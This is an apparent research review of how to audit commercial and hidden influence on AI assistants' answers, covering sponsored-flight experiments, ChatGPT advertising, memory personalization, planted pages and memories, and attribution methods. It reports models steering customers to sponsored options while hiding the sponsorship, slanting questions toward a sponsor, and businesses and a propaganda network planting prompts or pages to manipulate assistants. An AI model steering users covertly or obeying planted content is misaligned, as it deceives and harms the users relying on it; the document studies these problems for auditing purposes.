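Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the customer's money and γ is the weight it gives to the operator's. Most models recommended the expensive flight less often as it took up more of the customer's money. Their response to the size of the commission was less consistent. The request in the prompt may therefore influence the models more than the commission does, although a model that nearly always picks the sponsored flight can hardly pick it more often when the commission rises.

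In another experiment, the customer had already asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 did so every time. The researchers detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so a check of the facts in these answers would have missed the influence. Averaged over all the models, 65% of the answers that mentioned the alternative did not disclose that it was sponsored.

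### Coding the answers

Researchers usually have another model read and classify the answers, and mistakes at this step can be larger than the influence itself. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiments on twelve models and at first got badly wrong numbers because it allowed the judging model only 64 tokens (fragments of words) per verdict. Judging models that reason before answering used up the limit and returned nothing, so the software recorded "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original results suggested about 65%.

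In another error, the judge read the tested model's private reasoning along with its answer. Because the word "sponsoring" appeared in the reasoning, the judge recorded that the model had told the customer about the sponsorship. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. Neither error produced a warning, but a person who read a few dozen of the coded answers would probably have caught both.

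Repeating the coding protects against random errors. Rienecker and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the recommendations from each answer five times and took a majority vote. But all five runs used the same model and instructions, so they would all make a systematic error of the kind Maier and colleagues found.

For one experiment, Maier and colleagues used a keyword search instead. They asked models for help with urgent money problems under a system prompt that promoted payday lenders, then counted the answers that contained the lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan". All 200 answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o contained at least one of these terms. The search also counts answers that warn against these loans, but the researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to show this, since even if the search had counted all 30 correctly, its true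 error rate could be nearly 10%. An error of that size would not change the conclusion about payday lenders, but it could easily hide an influence of two percentage points.

The repeat also shows how a comparison across time can fail. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight less often than Maier and colleagues had expected from the original figures. They think this is most likely because the name "GPT-4o" covers several successive versions of the model.

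### Matched pairs and multiple comparisons

Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, measured how much a travel assistant steers customers towards packages that earn it commission. One model wrote a sales message knowing what the commission was. A second model played the traveller and rated the message for qualities such as trust and urgency, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a decision to accept or reject the package. Liu then replaced the sales message with a bare list of facts, keeping the traveller and the package the same. Across 143 such pairs, the acceptance rate was 7.69 percentage points higher with the sales message for one traveller model and 3.50 points higher for another.

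Because each pair shares a traveller and a package, Liu could use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the decision changed. In a longer run of 270 pairs with the second traveller model, the decision changed in eight, and in all eight the traveller accepted with the sales message and declined without it. If the message had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.8%. The 270 pairs were therefore enough to detect a gap of only three percentage points. Detecting that gap with unmatched answers could take more than 4,000 answers in each condition. Matching helps so much here because the decision follows a fixed rule. It usually helps less with a real assistant, which may answer differently the second time even when nothing has changed.

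Liu repeated the comparison at 36 combinations of two settings, which control how strongly a message can affect the traveller's decision. The largest gap was 10.49 points, but the largest of 36 results tends to be exaggerated. Liu allowed for this with a permutation test, which randomly swaps the labels on the two conditions many times and each time records the largest gap across all 36 combinations. For both traveller models, the real maximum was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

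The Bonferroni correction is simpler and divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The drug study's 12 models and 33 scenarios make 396 possible combinations. If advertising had no effect, about 20 of them would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. With the corrected threshold of about 0.013%, a tester would need about 620 answers per condition, instead of 220, to detect the 13-point gap in a single combination. A change from zero to 100% would pass easily even with 20 answers per condition, because chance would produce a split that extreme less than once in a billion tests.

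Liu's suggestion that a company could report "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100" sessions overstates what the test can support. In all 143 pairs, the decision was close enough for a message to change it, so the average traveller would probably be less affected. Nobody has checked whether the simulated travellers behave like real ones. The sales message also differs from the list of facts in both style and motive, so a better control would be a message from the same model without any information about commissions.

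### Steering through the assistant's questions

An assistant can also steer a customer through the questions it asks before recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with made-up products and simulated customers. In one example, headphones A are better on one feature, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares mostly about the feature where A is better, and a little about comfort, will truthfully answer "comfort". The assistant then recommends B, although A would suit the customer better.

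In the experiment, GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a separate recommender saw the products, the question and the answer but did not know who the sponsor was. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale, while asking it to stay helpful, did not change that rate. When the questioner was explicitly told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%. The experiment is small and artificial, and the mild instruction had no effect, so the results do not suggest that shopping assistants slant their questions on their own.

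Holding everything else fixed can hide a sponsor's influence. A tester might freeze the conversation, change only the sponsor and ask for a recommendation again. If the sponsor had already influenced the question the assistant asked, the recommendation would stay the same, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the sponsor had no effect. To detect this kind of influence, a paired test has to start before the assistant's first question and let the rest of the conversation run freely in both conditions.

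Checking the final recommendation would not have caught it either. Another model reviewed a sample of 20 targeted conversations and found the recommendation consistent with the customer's answer in every one. It detected the problem only when it assessed whether the question had covered the real trade-off.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026 and has promised throughout that the ads do not affect the answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. By October, the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

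Before launch, Geo News' *After ads, will ChatGPT responses remain trustworthy?* described the "Sponsored" block below the answer, which has a menu for hiding the advertisement, reporting it or asking ChatGPT about it. OpenAI considers the user's chats and past interactions with advertisements when choosing which one to show. A language model reads the chat and proposes candidate advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system then runs an auction. According to EconoTimes, all this happens separately from the system that writes the reply, so a fault in the advertising service does not delay the answer.

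If this description is accurate, the drug study does not show what happens in ChatGPT. Omar and colleagues put the advertisement into the model's input, whereas OpenAI says it places advertisements outside the answer. OpenAI also kept advertisements away from conversations about health when it began testing them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*. The option to ask ChatGPT about an advertisement may be an exception, because it presumably brings the advertisement's content into the conversation, where it could affect later answers.

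Separate systems also don't prove the broader promise, because an operator could favour advertisers through training or the system prompt without connecting the systems. The arrangement may also change. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) points to OpenAI's statement that it may "build new ways for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT".

Two obvious tests of OpenAI's claim would not work. The first compares a free account with a Plus account, which has no advertisements, but the two accounts use different models, which could also explain any difference in their answers. The second compares free answers with and without advertisements. Because the advertising system chooses advertisements based on the conversation, an answer that recommends a mattress brand may have attracted that brand's advertisement rather than been influenced by it.

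A better test would need an advertiser's help. The mattress company could switch its ChatGPT campaign on and off at random, perhaps for a day at a time, while testers ask the same questions from similar free accounts and count how often the answers recommend its mattresses. This would change the payment without changing the model. The test would have to run in ChatGPT itself, since the API may behave differently. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% would take about 8,400 answers in each condition, and more if the answers vary from day to day. If the two rates were equal, the testers could rule out an influence larger than about 1.4 points, but not a smaller one.

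OpenAI could run a cleaner version by withholding advertisements from a random group of free accounts and comparing their answers with those of other free accounts. This would test every advertiser at once, provided OpenAI also switched off any access the advertising system has to the answers in the group without advertisements. Neither test would detect a bias towards advertisers that the model learned in training, because the same model would answer in both conditions.

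## Auditing what memory does to one person's answers

Memory differs from person to person, so an auditor can learn less about other accounts from testing one than they could with an advertisement, which has the same text for everyone who sees it. If a note about back pain changes one user's mattress recommendations, other accounts may contain nothing like it. An auditor who opens a new ChatGPT account finds no memories to test.

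### From an old chat to a new answer

A language model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026), so the model does not learn from a chat while it is answering. It appears to remember because the product keeps a store outside the model and puts selected parts of it back into the prompt. A detail from an old chat passes through four steps before it can influence a new answer.

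| Step | What the software does | What a ChatGPT user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Picks details out of past chats, files and connected apps | The chats and files, but not how the software chose from them |
| Storage | Keeps the details as separate notes or as a running summary | A summary page, which may leave details out |
| Selection | Chooses what seems relevant to the new question | A list of sources under some answers, which may be incomplete |
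| Insertion | Adds the chosen text to the model's input | Nothing directly |

Extraction used to be easier to follow. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it wrote individual notes, and only during a conversation. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on many past chats at once, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a new system built on that process. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that the process also revises memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. An auditor who reads the memory in August may therefore find different text from what influenced an answer in June. Extraction can also pick up sentences that a third party planted in a document the user pasted.

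An assistant's memory page is a poor guide to what it has stored. In June and July 2026, for *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika for two invented people. They worked 83 personal details into ordinary-looking chats, choosing details so unusual that an assistant could hardly guess them. They then deleted the chats, left the memory in place, and compared what the memory page showed with what the assistant revealed when they asked about each detail by name.

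On average across the five assistants, the memory pages showed about 21% of the details and the specific questions revealed about 42%. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT and zero for Claude, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details. Some of the extra details may have come from traces of the deleted chats rather than from memory, and the test used only two invented people. Still, a user who wants to know whether ChatGPT remembers their back pain is better off asking about back pain than asking "What do you remember about me?", since that general question revealed 19 points less than the specific ones.

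Even when an operator shows the user nothing, an observer can partly infer a hidden profile from the assistant's repeated choices. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* by looking for preferences that persisted across different tasks. This is also a privacy risk, because a stranger who deals with someone's assistant can make the same inferences.

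An assistant may store a detail without using it, because the software may never select it or the model may ignore it once it is in the input. But models seem to be bad at ignoring irrelevant details. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The software finds a note that this person likes strong rhythms, because the note and the request are both about music, and the model recommends fast tracks. In tests where the right response was to disregard a preference, people recognised this 86% of the time. Four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, although the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. GPT-5, the newest of the four, scored 12%. Assistants now use newer models, so the exact rates are dated.

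### Simulated users, real users and donated records

Jarin and colleagues used sock puppets, artificial users that an auditor creates. The auditor knows exactly what each one has told the assistant and can change a single detail, but a list of 83 planted facts doesn't resemble a real person's history. In a field evaluation, real users ask the assistant set questions from their own accounts. This tests the assistant with real histories but gives the auditor much less control.

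For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 questions into their own accounts. They also sent the same questions repeatedly through the API with no user history. One question asked for five companies the user might like. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the users' answers, while Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. On all nine questions that asked for recommendations, the users' accounts produced more varied answers than the API.

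The researchers then tried to reproduce this variety with three kinds of sock puppet. Some had a random conversation from a public collection placed before the question, some had a conversation on a related subject, and some had a short invented profile, such as a retired person with eight grandchildren. The borrowed conversations produced less variety than the real accounts, while the profiles tended to produce more. Even sock puppets that matched the variety of the real accounts could be a bad substitute, because their recommendations might be quite different from those real users get.

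The fall from 93% to 35% may not be due to memory alone, because the two settings differed in other ways. The chat page adds a system prompt and other layers that the API lacks, and the two tend to cite different websites. The study also asked ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in their standing instructions, so it may overstate personalization for people who normally do neither. Half of the 1,606 people who started did not finish, some because they were reluctant to log in. Of the 32 chats the researchers inspected, four contained earlier conversation, although participants had been told to start afresh each time.

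Another problem is that each participant asked each question only once. A rate of 35% could mean that memory settles the matter, so that 35% of users always see Tesla. It could also mean that memory has no influence and every user sees Tesla 35% of the time. Asking everyone twice would help to separate these cases. If pᵢ is the chance that user i sees Tesla, then

share of users who see Tesla both times = average of pᵢ².

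This is 35% in the first case and 0.35², or about 12%, in the second. A figure in between would show how much users differ, though some of that difference might come from their location or product version.

A cleaner field evaluation would compare answers from the same person's account with and without personalization. ChatGPT's temporary chats do not create or update memories, and the user can choose at the start of each one whether it draws on existing memories. A user can therefore ask the same question many times in both kinds of temporary chat without earlier answers affecting later ones. The unpersonalized kind also leaves out standing instructions and plugins, so a difference would show that personalization affected the answers but not that memory was the cause. A user who has neither could attribute the difference to memory with more confidence.

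In a data donation, users give researchers their own exported records. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used donations from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had exercised their legal right to a copy of their data. The exports recorded each time ChatGPT wrote to its memory. The researchers traced each of these records back to the user's message just before it, which gave them 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

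ChatGPT created 96% of these memories after messages that contained no request such as "remember" or "note that". Under the definitions in European data-protection law, 28% of the memories contained personal data and 7% contained data from the specially protected categories, most often health. ChatGPT had stored health information about roughly 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked. These shares are approximate, since GPT-4o classified the memories and its labels matched those of the human annotators only 74% of the time.

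In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed a larger set of donated records, from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found almost the same share of unrequested memories, above 95%. Both teams searched for trigger words, so they would have missed requests phrased another way, such as "from now on, call me Sam". The records also predate the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which gathers memories in the background by design. Its exports may no longer link each memory to a particular message.

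Donated records are the best evidence of what a real account contains, but they can't show how those contents affect the assistant's answers. A record may include the note about back pain and a later recommendation of a firm mattress, but not the answer the same person would have received without the note.

### Adding and removing one memory

To find out what a note does, a tester has to add it or remove it. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) automates such a test to help an assistant decide what to store. In one example, a user asks where to take a vegetarian colleague for dinner. If the assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian", it may object three weeks later when the user wants to go to a steakhouse for their own birthday.

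For each candidate memory, a model writes three future requests. The memory should help with the first and make no difference to the second. The third changes something, such as the person concerned, so that relying on the memory could be a mistake. The model answers each request once with the memory and once without it. A judging model that does not know which answer is which picks the better one. A further check, which does see the memory, labels its effect:

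- Useful: the answer is accurately tailored and stays within what the memory supports.
- Unnecessary: the memory appears where it is irrelevant but does no harm.
- Risky: the answer confuses two people, for example, or stretches the memory too far.
- Neutral: the memory made no real difference.

The system turns the labels into points and averages them. Suppose a memory is useful on the first request (+1), unnecessary on the second (−0.5) and risky on the third (−1.5). Its score is (1 − 0.5 − 1.5)/3, or about −0.33, and the assistant does not store it.

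Zhang and colleagues compared these decisions with users' own choices about 1,079 memories. The system agreed with the users 75% of the time, but storing everything would have done nearly as well, because users wanted to keep 72% of the memories. The system rejected only 39% of the memories that users did not want. A version running on GPT-5.6 Sol rejected about 55%, judging by its figures. The original version was worst at spotting memories that an assistant had applied in the wrong setting, catching four out of 31.

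Part of the difficulty is that the test compares only one answer from each condition. To decide whether the memory was responsible, the system relies on a labelling step that uses a model's opinion rather than a measurement, and its accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers left that step out. Someone checking their own account would do better to ask the question about 40 times with the note and 40 times without it, which is enough to detect a rise from 30% to 60% in how often the assistant recommends a brand.

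It also helps to try an altered note. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares answers given with no memory, with the real memory and with a changed version of it. If "knee pain" changes the mattress recommendation as much as "back pain" does, the assistant is probably reacting to any mention of pain.

An operator can't replace the experiment by comparing logged answers in which the software selected a note with those in which it didn't. The comparison would mislead, because the software selects the note about back pain for questions about mattresses and not for questions about tax. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) deals with this by intervening on the selection. It reserves some places in the prompt for the memories under study instead of letting the ranking system fill them. Outsiders can't do this, since they don't control what ChatGPT selects.

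A judging model may be a poor way to decide whether a change is useful. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare answers to their own ChatGPT questions, written with and without their own memories. Over about 1,000 comparisons, they did not consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and sometimes strongly preferred the ones that didn't. Automatic judges chose the answers with memory substantially more often than the users did. The test by Zhang and colleagues may well apply its "useful" label too generously for the same reason, which would fit its tendency to keep memories that users wanted removed.

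### Profiles that models make up

A user who traces an influence back to a stored detail may find that they never said it. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models invent things about people. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, for example that someone was a software engineer, went rock climbing and had a cat. The models then carried out six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's apartment. A separate model classified each of the 143,616 resulting claims as repeating the facts, extending them by one sensible step, relying on a stereotype or having no basis at all.

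On average, 41.6% of a model's claims were stereotyped or baseless. The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It was higher for people who fitted a stereotype (45%) than for people who defied one (37%).

These rates probably reflect the tasks more than everyday use. Describing a stranger's apartment from three facts requires making things up, and 58% of the claims in that task went beyond the evidence, compared with 27% in the gift task. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer, the judge marked at most 4.6% of the inferences as wrong. The claims also came from text the models had written on request, not from an assistant's memory. Dash and colleagues examined real ChatGPT memories, and a model judged that 77% stated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% were reasonable inferences and 9% had weak or no support.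 Some of that 9% came from uploaded files that the judging model couldn't see. Others were small leaps, such as noting that a user likes Nirvana after the user asked for similar bands.

Small inferential leaps may still add up. Sun and colleagues simulated eight rounds of conversation in which each model kept a profile of the user. GPT-5.5's profile grew from about 18 inferred details to 125, and the researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because the user later contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 kept a note about an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. This was a pilot with two invented users. The growth is unsurprising because the models were instructed to retain earlier details, but their failure to correct mistakes is more worrying.

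Asking the model to check its own profile helps only up to a point. Most of the models could identify reasonably well which of their own answers contained the most guesswork. But the amount of guesswork a model reports is a poor basis for comparing it with other models. Qwen3-8B labeled 13% of its claims as unsupported, against the judge's 49%, while Kimi-K2.5 labeled 58%, against the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that flagged less guesswork tended to produce more of it, although with so few models this could be chance.

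### Finding one memory among 64

Suppose a user's assistant recommends brand B 60% of the time with memory on, but only 30% of the time with memory off. The account holds 64 separate memories, and one of them causes the difference. Testing them one by one could take 64 rounds. Instead, the tester can copy 32 of the memories into a clean account and ask the question again to measure the rate. If the rate is near 60%, the memory causing the difference is among those 32, and if it is near 30%, that memory is among the rest. The tester then splits the group containing it in the same way, and repeats this until one memory is left, which takes log₂ 64 = 6 rounds in total.

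Each round has to be reliable, because a single error leads the tester to blame the wrong memory. Suppose the tester collects ten answers per round and concludes that the tested group contains the responsible memory if five or more answers recommend brand B. The tester would get any one round right about 84% of the time, but all six right only 36% of the time. With 60 answers per round and a threshold of 27, the chance of getting all six right rises to about 95%. This takes 360 answers, plus those needed to establish the rates of 60% and 30%. Testing every memory separately with the same overall reliability would take roughly 6,400 answers.

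The method assumes that a single memory causes the effect. Suppose memory 10 records that the user praised brand B, memory 40 records that they own its bed frame, and either one is enough to raise the rate of brand B answers to 60%. The halving search finds one of them, say memory 10. The user deletes it, asks again and still gets brand B 60% of the time, because memory 40 is still there. A tester who doesn't check again after the deletion will wrongly report that it worked.

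A combination of memories is harder to find. Suppose brand B makes a cheap, firm mattress, and the assistant favours it only when it knows about both the user's back pain (memory 10) and their tight budget (memory 40). If the tester loads memories 1 to 32, the rate stays at 30%, so the search moves on to memories 33 to 64 without testing them as a group, which would not produce the influence either. Every later round also gives 30%, and after six rounds the search ends at a memory that has nothing to do with mattresses. Loading that memory by itself would reveal the error but not the cause. The 64 memories form 2,016 possible pairs, too many to test one at a time.

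A different search handles both cases. The tester starts with all 64 memories and finds how many must be removed, in order from the first, before the influence disappears. Halving works here too, and takes six rounds. The tester removes the first 32, then the first 48 if the influence remains or only the first 16 if it has gone, and so on. If either memory is enough, the influence disappears when memory 40 is removed. The tester then restores everything except memory 40, sees that the influence is back, and repeats the search to find memory 10. If the influence needs both memories, it disappears when memory 10 is removed, and removing only that memory from the full set is enough to stop it.

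Even this search can fail if some memories have the opposite effect. If memory 20 records that the user once returned a product to brand B, it may cancel the effect of memory 40 while it is present. Removing more memories can then bring the influence back, so the influence no longer disappears at a single point.

In ChatGPT, the harder problem may be getting 64 separate memories to work with. The newer system keeps a broad summary that it continually updates, and correcting one line of it may not change everything the assistant draws on. Some users can switch back to the older list of individual memories and copy it into another account. That list leaves out whatever ChatGPT takes directly from past chats, so the tester should first check that the copied list reproduces the 60%. If it doesn't, the cause is probably not on the list.

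## Tracing an answer to web pages and training data

An answer can draw on memories, which are short notes about one person, and on two much larger bodies of text: the web pages that the search has just returned and the trillions of words used to train the model. The influence of a web page is easier to trace, because the operator can delete the page from the model's input and run the model again. To do the same for a page in the training data, the developer would have to retrain the model without it.

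### Citations and causes

When ChatGPT recommends a mattress and links to a magazine review, the model may have favoured the brand since its training and cited the review because it happened to support that choice. A page that the answer doesn't cite may also have swayed the choice. Most readers will assume that the linked review is the reason for the recommendation.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. If the model misreads a page and writes something false, that page caused the claim but doesn't support it. A reader who checks the links will find no page that supports the claim and will think the model invented it.

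Models often fail to report what influenced them, but training can make their reports more accurate. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model stated that it had relied on nothing in 59% of the training examples where a suggestion had influenced its answer. Its reports became more accurate after the researchers trained it on test results showing whether changing the input changed the answer.

### Deleting passages at random

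ContextCite measures causes by deletion. The software splits the retrieved text into pieces, usually sentences, and deletes a random selection of them. It then computes how probable the original answer is, given what remains. After doing this for many random selections, it fits a linear model:

log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if the software kept piece i and 0 if it deleted it, and b is the log-odds with every piece deleted. The weight wᵢ is the score of piece i. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability.

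Suppose, for illustration, that a search returns a magazine review, a shop page and an encyclopedia article, and the assistant answers "brand B".

| Passages kept | Probability of "brand B" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the review nor the shop page | 5% | −3 |
| Shop page | 12% | −2 |
| Review | 50% | 0 |
| Review and shop page | 73% | 1 |

If the encyclopedia article makes no difference in any row, the weights are 3 for the review, 1 for the shop page and 0 for the article. The shop page adds 7 percentage points by itself but 23 when the review is also there. The method uses log-odds because the shop page adds one unit on that scale in both cases.

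With three passages, a tester can try all eight combinations. Trying every combination of 98 sentences is impossible, but in one example of that size Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 random combinations. A statement usually depends on a handful of sentences, so they used a fitting procedure called the lasso, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

The ContextCite paper tested the method on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Even with only 32 deletions, it matched or beat the alternatives, such as choosing the sentences closest in meaning to the answer. When the context included planted instructions meant to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. A page that praises a product in ordinary language would probably stand out less.

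Random deletion also detects redundant passages, which deleting one at a time would miss. Suppose two reviews praise brand B and either one is enough to raise the log-odds from −3 to 0. Random deletion sometimes removes both together, so each review gets a weight of about 1.5. However, the weights would also be 1.5 if both reviews were needed to raise the log-odds. The tester can tell these cases apart by deleting one review from the full set. The probability that the model names brand B stays at 50% if either review is enough, and falls to 5% if both are needed.

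The method can score a single sentence of the answer, but it then holds the earlier sentences fixed. If the first sentence recommends brand B, the model will probably stay with it in the second sentence whatever the pages contain. A tester should therefore score the first mention of the brand.

The weights describe only one answer, so the next answer needs a new set of deletions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid this by learning to estimate the weights from the model's attention, the internal weighting that links each new word to earlier ones. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to delete passages one at a time, partly by running the deletions on a smaller model. The smaller model's scores match the original model's behaviour less well.

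An operator can use all of these methods, but a ChatGPT user can't see the probabilities or the pages that the answer doesn't cite. Someone who has the pages and API access could estimate each probability by counting how often repeated answers name the brand, but testing 32 deletion patterns with 60 answers each would take 1,920 answers. Deletion also tests only how the model uses the pages, not how the search selects them. If the review disappeared from the web, the search might return another page based on the same press release.

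### Planted pages and planted memories

Some of the text that reaches an assistant is meant to steer it. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts designed to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The prompts came from 31 legitimate businesses in 14 industries, including one that sold security products.

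Microsoft counted attempts to plant memories, whether or not they worked, so its count doesn't show how many users have a planted memory. It says that the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

Governments have similar incentives. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation that presents itself as a human rights group. The European Union and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers took 50 claims from its articles, including one that Ukraine was putting soldiers' bodies into meat products, and then questioned models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral in English, German and French.

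*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the 3,000 answers served the operation's purpose by endorsing its claims or treating them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the claims without warning about the source. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that about 52% rejected or debunked the claims. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once.

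Every question came from the operation's own claims, so the 16.6% doesn't measure how common Russian propaganda is in ordinary answers. It also doesn't show how much the planted pages changed the answers, since a model may go along with a claim just because the question contains it. Asking the same questions with the foundation's pages removed from the search results would show how much those pages mattered. OpenAI replied that the study had used a since-retired model that was available only through the API, not in ChatGPT.

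An invented product can make it easier to tell whether an answer came from web pages or training data. Marketplace, an American business news programme, describes a researcher who made up a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. The brand didn't exist when the model's training ended, so the recommendation must have come from text it received later. This case shows that planted information can change a recommendation, but not how often that happens.

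Planted pages can also end up in training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found pages from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. Developers may filter such pages out, and any that remain may have no measurable effect on the finished model.

### Estimating the effect of a training example

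The direct way to measure what one training example did is to train the model again without it and compare the two models. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write it as

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The terms are:

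- z is a training example, and q is the answer under investigation, together with its question.
- L is the loss, which is high when the model considers a text improbable.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number gives the rate at which the loss on z changes as that weight increases.
- H is the Hessian, a square table that describes how the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of one example into the shift in the weights that remains once the other examples have pulled back.
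- The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added, after H⁻¹ has acted on one of them.

A positive score predicts that removing z will make the answer less probable. With N training examples, the predicted rise in the loss is about I(z, q)/N.

The formula comes from giving z a tiny amount of extra weight, ε, in training. This slightly shifts the model's trained weights θ, at the rate dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z) when ε = 0. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N. The influence function relies on the approximation that the weights change linearly between ε = 0 and that point.

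A model with a single weight shows how good this approximation can be. Suppose the weight is trained to minimise the squared error on ten numbers that average 5, so it ends up at 5. If one of the ten numbers is 14, the formula predicts that removing it will lower the weight by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9, to 4.1. Retraining on the other nine gives exactly 4.

Language models fit the assumptions much less well. The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop before the weights settle. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even exact retraining gives a noisy answer, because two training runs differ by chance. Testing examples one at a time can also miss the effect of a group, such as a thousand copies of the same review.

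The calculation is also enormous. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and every training example has a gradient of 7 billion numbers. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and simplify the Hessian, for example by treating each layer of the model separately. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used one such simplification to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The assistant whose answers it studied ran on a larger model. The scores covered only pretraining, so they indicate which texts made an answer possible but don't explain why the finished assistant preferred it to another.

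Two methods can disagree about which training example matters most without either being wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, used an image classifier simple enough that they could accurately calculate the effects of removing examples and of giving them extra weight. The two changes produced different rankings. An auditor who reports a training example as influential should therefore specify which change the score describes.

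### Finding matching text

A much faster approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models. The largest model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that searches all of it in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

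The tool is fast because the team sorted the text in advance, so looking up a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made of the rarest words, and shows up to ten documents for each. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool showed web pages with the same words.

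Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret these documents as causes of the answer. Thousands of pages may recommend a firm mattress for back pain in nearly the same words, and the model might have written the sentence without any particular one of them. A missing match doesn't rule out a document's influence either, because a model can learn a claim from one text and express it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a version of this problem in computer code. Renaming the variables broke up the matching stretches, and for longer passages OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival tool at ranking the true source.

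A match shows that the model's training data contained a phrase, and it gives an investigator documents to examine. Influence functions estimate how training documents affected an answer, but running them over trillions of tokens takes too much computation. An outsider investigating ChatGPT can use neither method, because both require the training data and influence functions also require the model's weights.

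### Checking the attributions by retraining

If an attribution method has found the training examples that influenced a model's behaviour, removing them and retraining should change that behaviour more than removing the same number of random examples. Several teams have tried this on models small enough to retrain.

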